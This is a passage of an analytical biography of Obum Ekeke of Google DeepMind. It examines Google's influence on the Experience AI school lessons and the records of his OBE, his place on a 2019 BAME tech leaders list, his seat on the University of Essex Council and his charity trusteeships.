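A company that sells AI has an interest in how schools teach it. Google (2025) offers schools its AI training "alongside our products that power education", and children who grow comfortable with AI are future customers. Google DeepMind and Google.org have paid for Experience AI, and the company has influenced its content. Welch wrote that 15 of the company's scientists and engineers contributed by drafting definitions of key concepts, suggesting research to highlight and appearing in the videos. In September 2025 the Raspberry Pi Foundation added a chatbot, which runs on Google's Gemini, to the programme's website to answer teachers' questions.

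The company's name also matters to teachers. Kim Williams, head of computing at an English school, told the Foundation that it was reassuring to get lessons from Google DeepMind and the Foundation because her department then knew it was giving pupils the right messages. Teachers who trust the material for that reason may be less likely to notice what it leaves out.

Ekeke answers in the podcast that the lessons explain how AI works instead of training pupils to use particular tools, and that the Raspberry Pi Foundation supplied the teaching expertise. The Foundation's own account supports him. It based the lessons on its research centre's work and compared them with UNESCO's framework for teaching students about AI. It also avoids words and pictures that make AI seem human, so that pupils see AI as technology that people create and govern. A course written purely to sell AI would be unlikely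 to do this. The lessons also cover biased data, and the Foundation says that AI literacy includes questioning the technology.

This is a good reply to the charge that the lessons are advertising, but it does not settle whether the choice of examples is balanced. Welch's main example, a project in which Google DeepMind helped ecologists study animals in the Serengeti, is probably a fine way to teach machine learning, and it also shows the company at its best. New money may reduce the dependence on Google, though the two new funders the Foundation names, the Broadcom and Infosys foundations, are also named after technology companies. Google's *Our latest commitments in AI and learning* lists the Raspberry Pi Foundation among the first recipients from a further $30 million fund, for work on how students learn to code. An independent review of what the lessons include and omit would be more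 informative than the list of funders.

Entering AI also does not guarantee people a say in what gets built, because a company could recruit from every background and still leave those decisions to the same few executives. DeepMind partly conceded this in 2022, when it called early education "just one part" of correcting long-standing imbalances in the field.

Ekeke gave his fullest answer at Cambridge, where he said the fellowships should help underrepresented researchers reach academic and other leadership roles. In the podcast he described support from school to postdoctoral research, and said that leadership could mean training the next generation as a professor, working in industry or starting a company. This addresses part of the problem, because a professor chooses research questions and students, and the fellows work without direction from Google DeepMind. But few people hold such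 posts, and independence from the company also means having no say in its products. The teachers who advised on LearnLM were closer to a product, but they too could only offer opinions, which the company could accept or reject.

The company's 2023 education page set out a vision of making AI "more representative of society". The current Google DeepMind page describes a goal of making AI more accessible, which is less about who should build it. Ekeke was still arguing for a more representative workforce in November 2024.

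## The OBE, other recognition and public appointments

Official records list Ekeke's OBE, his seat on a university's governing body and his work as a charity trustee. These records are more reliable for dates and positions than company announcements.

### The OBE

The London Gazette, the British government's official journal, recorded the award under his full name, Obumneke Ndudirim Ekeke, in its *New Year Honours List* of 1 January 2022. The citation is for services to computing and AI education and "to Championing Diversity and Inclusion in the Technology Sector".

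Shortening Ekeke's citation to "services to education" would be inaccurate, because his full citation names the subjects he worked on and adds a second reason that extends beyond education. "Services to education" is also a separate citation, given on the same page of the Gazette for the OBEs of Mohammed Shabir Fazal, a headteacher in Manchester, and Raymond Francis Friel, the former chief executive of Plymouth CAST Trust.

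The OBE is the fourth of five ranks in the Order of the British Empire, below the CBE and above the MBE. The top two ranks make the holder a knight or dame. OBE holders get no title but can put the letters after their names. The honour usually goes to people who have played a major part in their local area or whose work has made them known nationally in their field.

Anyone can nominate a person for an honour, and government departments also put names forward. Committees of senior officials and independent experts assess the nominations, with each committee covering a field such as education or science. Their recommendations go to the Prime Minister and then to the monarch, who in January 2022 was Queen Elizabeth II. Experts outside Google and DeepMind therefore probably judged Ekeke's work. But the committees rely partly on information from nominators and supporters, who can include an employer.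 The government keeps nominations confidential, so the public does not know who proposed him or what they wrote.

The Gazette also does not link the award to an employer or programme. It gives a job or position for 38 of the 47 people on the page, but not for Ekeke. UKRI, the public body that funds much British research, congratulated 14 new OBEs whose work it had funded or who had some link with it. Ekeke is the only one whose organisation it did not name.

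The date of the OBE rules out some of Ekeke's later work as a reason for it. By January 2022 he had been at DeepMind for a little over two years. The company had not yet announced its schools programme with six charities, and the first Experience AI lessons and the master's course in Cape Town were more than a year away. The DeepMind scholarships were already running, and they fit both parts of the citation because they paid for AI degrees and were meant for underrepresented groups. The reference to computing education better fits his last years at Google, when he ran coding programmes for schools. The honour most likely covers his work at both companies, and perhaps some unpaid work as well.

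### The 2019 list of technology leaders

Ekeke's biography in the Essex register, which Morris compiled, also places him in the Financial Times's top 10 most influential "BAME" (black, Asian and minority ethnic) leaders in UK technology for 2019. However, according to Wired-Gov's *Top 100 Most Influential BAME Leaders in UK Tech* (2019), Inclusive Boards, a firm that recruits board members, produced the list in partnership with the newspaper. The list had 100 names and was the second in a yearly series.

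Inclusive Boards put Ekeke at number 10 and listed him under his first DeepMind title. Only the top 10 are numbered, and the rest appear alphabetically by first name. Reshma Sohoni, who co-founded the investment fund Seedcamp, came first. Others above him included a cybersecurity specialist, an adviser on digital health and the head of the gene-sequencing company Oxford Nanopore.

Such different careers are hard to rank by a single measure. In its introduction to the list, Inclusive Boards says it wanted to present role models to future senior leaders, but it doesn't explain how it chose or ordered the names. Ekeke's tenth place is therefore best read as an opinion that he was among the leading figures, and his exact position means little.

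The list was public by 13 November 2019, about two months after he joined DeepMind. It shows DeepMind's name beside his, but he did almost all the work that could have earned him a place on it while he was at Google.

The list was also part of a campaign by Inclusive Boards to get companies to appoint more BAME board members and senior leaders. Wired-Gov cited the firm's 2018 research, which found that 74.5 per cent of boards in the technology sector had no BAME members and that BAME people made up 8.5 per cent of the sector's senior leaders. As a recruiter, Inclusive Boards stood to gain business if companies changed this, so it had a reason to publicise successful people, but no obvious reason to prefer Ekeke to anyone else.

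His entry lists two positions in school computing that his later biographies omit. He was on the management board of Computing At School, which guides people involved in teaching the subject in the UK. He also belonged to a group that the government's digital department had set up to help teachers in England with the new computing curriculum. Google had paid to train the same teachers, so he may have represented the company in the group. The entry gives no dates for either role, but both were current in late 2019. Of his unpaid work, the OBE is most likely to have recognised these roles, because they directly concerned computing education and he held them shortly before the award.

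### The University of Essex Council

In June 2020 the University of Essex announced Ekeke as one of three new external members of its Council. The others were Danny Lopez, who ran a cybersecurity firm, and Pravina Ladva, a technology executive at the insurer Swiss Re. In the university's records, however, Ekeke's membership begins on 1 August 2021. Its 2024–25 accounts list two three-year terms, the second ending on 31 July 2027. Morris combines them into a single period with the same start and end dates.

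None of these records explains the delay, but older membership lists suggest that Council had no free seat for him. It then had 10 places for ordinary external members. The University of Essex accounts for 2019–20 and *Previous Members of Council* (Morris, 2023), a register of former members, can be used to match each new member to a vacancy.

| New member | First day | How a seat came free |
|---|---|---|
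| Danny Lopez | 19 May 2020 | Hayley White had left in autumn 2019 |
| Pravina Ladva | 1 August 2020 | Paul Jackson became a Pro-Chancellor that day, which moved him to a different category of member |
| Obum Ekeke | 1 August 2021 | Elizabeth Hall and Kathryn Harrison-Thomas both left the day before |

After Lopez and Ladva joined, all 10 places were full until the end of July 2021. Ekeke started the next day. The University of Essex's *Financial Statements 2021-22* show that the second place stayed vacant throughout that academic year. Essex probably recruited the three together and had Ekeke wait until there was room. He may have attended some meetings as an observer in the meantime, since the university sometimes allows this for future members, as it did for the charity executive Julie Bentley in 2023, but Morris lists no such period for him.

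A university council is roughly equivalent to a company's board of directors. At Essex, it is responsible for strategy, the annual budget, buildings, staffing, and health and safety, and oversees the Students' Union. A separate body, the Senate, has the highest authority over teaching and research. The council had 25 members when Essex announced Ekeke's appointment and has since shrunk to 19, 11 of them from outside the university.

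Council members have legal duties as trustees of the University of Essex, which is a charity, and must accept collective responsibility for Council's decisions. The university expects them to give about 12 days a year, plus up to four more if they join a committee. In 2024–25 Council held six ordinary meetings, a special meeting and an away day. According to the university's advertisement *External Council Members* (2024), the work is unpaid and members are offered only travel and subsistence expenses.

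After the financial year ended in July 2025, Council decided to leave the university's Southend campus. Essex expected this to reduce the book value of its property and equipment by about £48 million. Even with savings from staff cuts, it forecast spending of £276 million in 2026–27 against income of £266 million. Ekeke's term covers this period, so if he was still serving, then whatever he argued, he shares responsibility for the decision to leave Southend.

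His job could also create a conflict of interest, because Google DeepMind gives money to universities and he has led that work. To manage such conflicts, Essex asks members to declare outside interests. In August 2023 he declared his DeepMind post and stated that he had no material related party transactions, which are significant dealings between the university and its members or organisations connected with them. If DeepMind had later offered Essex a large grant, he would have needed to update the declaration and stay out of the decision.

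Essex reappointed Ekeke to its Council for a second term in 2024, on the recommendation of its Nominations Committee. This suggests the university was satisfied with him, although reappointment is common there. Four of the other external members in the 2024–25 accounts, which the auditor signed on 5 January 2026, had reached a third term. Unless he left early, Ekeke was still on Council in December 2026, with almost eight months of his term remaining.

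### Charity trusteeships

When Essex announced Ekeke's appointment in 2020, it also described him as a trustee of two charities, UK Youth and MetamorphoseAfrica. Trustees share legal responsibility for running a charity and are usually unpaid.

UK Youth is a national charity that supports youth work. It runs programmes to develop young people's skills, helps local youth organisations and owns an outdoor activity centre with more than 30,000 visitors a year. Its work is much broader than computing, so Ekeke's trusteeship shows an interest in young people's opportunities beyond his subject at Google and DeepMind.

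He was on UK Youth's board by June 2020 and still declared the position in August 2023. By August 2026, UK Youth's website listed a chair and seven other trustees but not him, so he had left during those three years.

MetamorphoseAfrica was closer to his professional work. It aimed to teach young Africans digital marketing and other computer skills so that they could find jobs, and it planned to operate in Nigeria, England and Wales. According to *MetamorphoseAfrica*, its entry in the Charity Commission's register, he became one of its four trustees on 14 May 2020. The charity registered five months later.

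The training charity seems never to have become established. It reported no income or spending in any of the five years to May 2025, so it probably did very little, although volunteers could have taught without pay. The register shows no sign that it trained anyone. Ekeke's trusteeship is evidence that he supported its aims.

He did not include MetamorphoseAfrica in his August 2023 declaration to Essex, although the Charity Commission still listed him as a trustee two years later. He may have considered it inactive, and a charity without money was unlikely to cause a conflict of interest.

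By July 2025 MetamorphoseAfrica had applied to close. On 10 July the Commission gave notice that it would dissolve the charity after three months unless someone showed why it should not. Dissolution would end Ekeke's trusteeship. On 24 August the charity filed its latest accounts on time, along with overdue accounts for four earlier years, the oldest more than three years late. All four trustees shared the duty to file, and the register does not identify who handled the paperwork.
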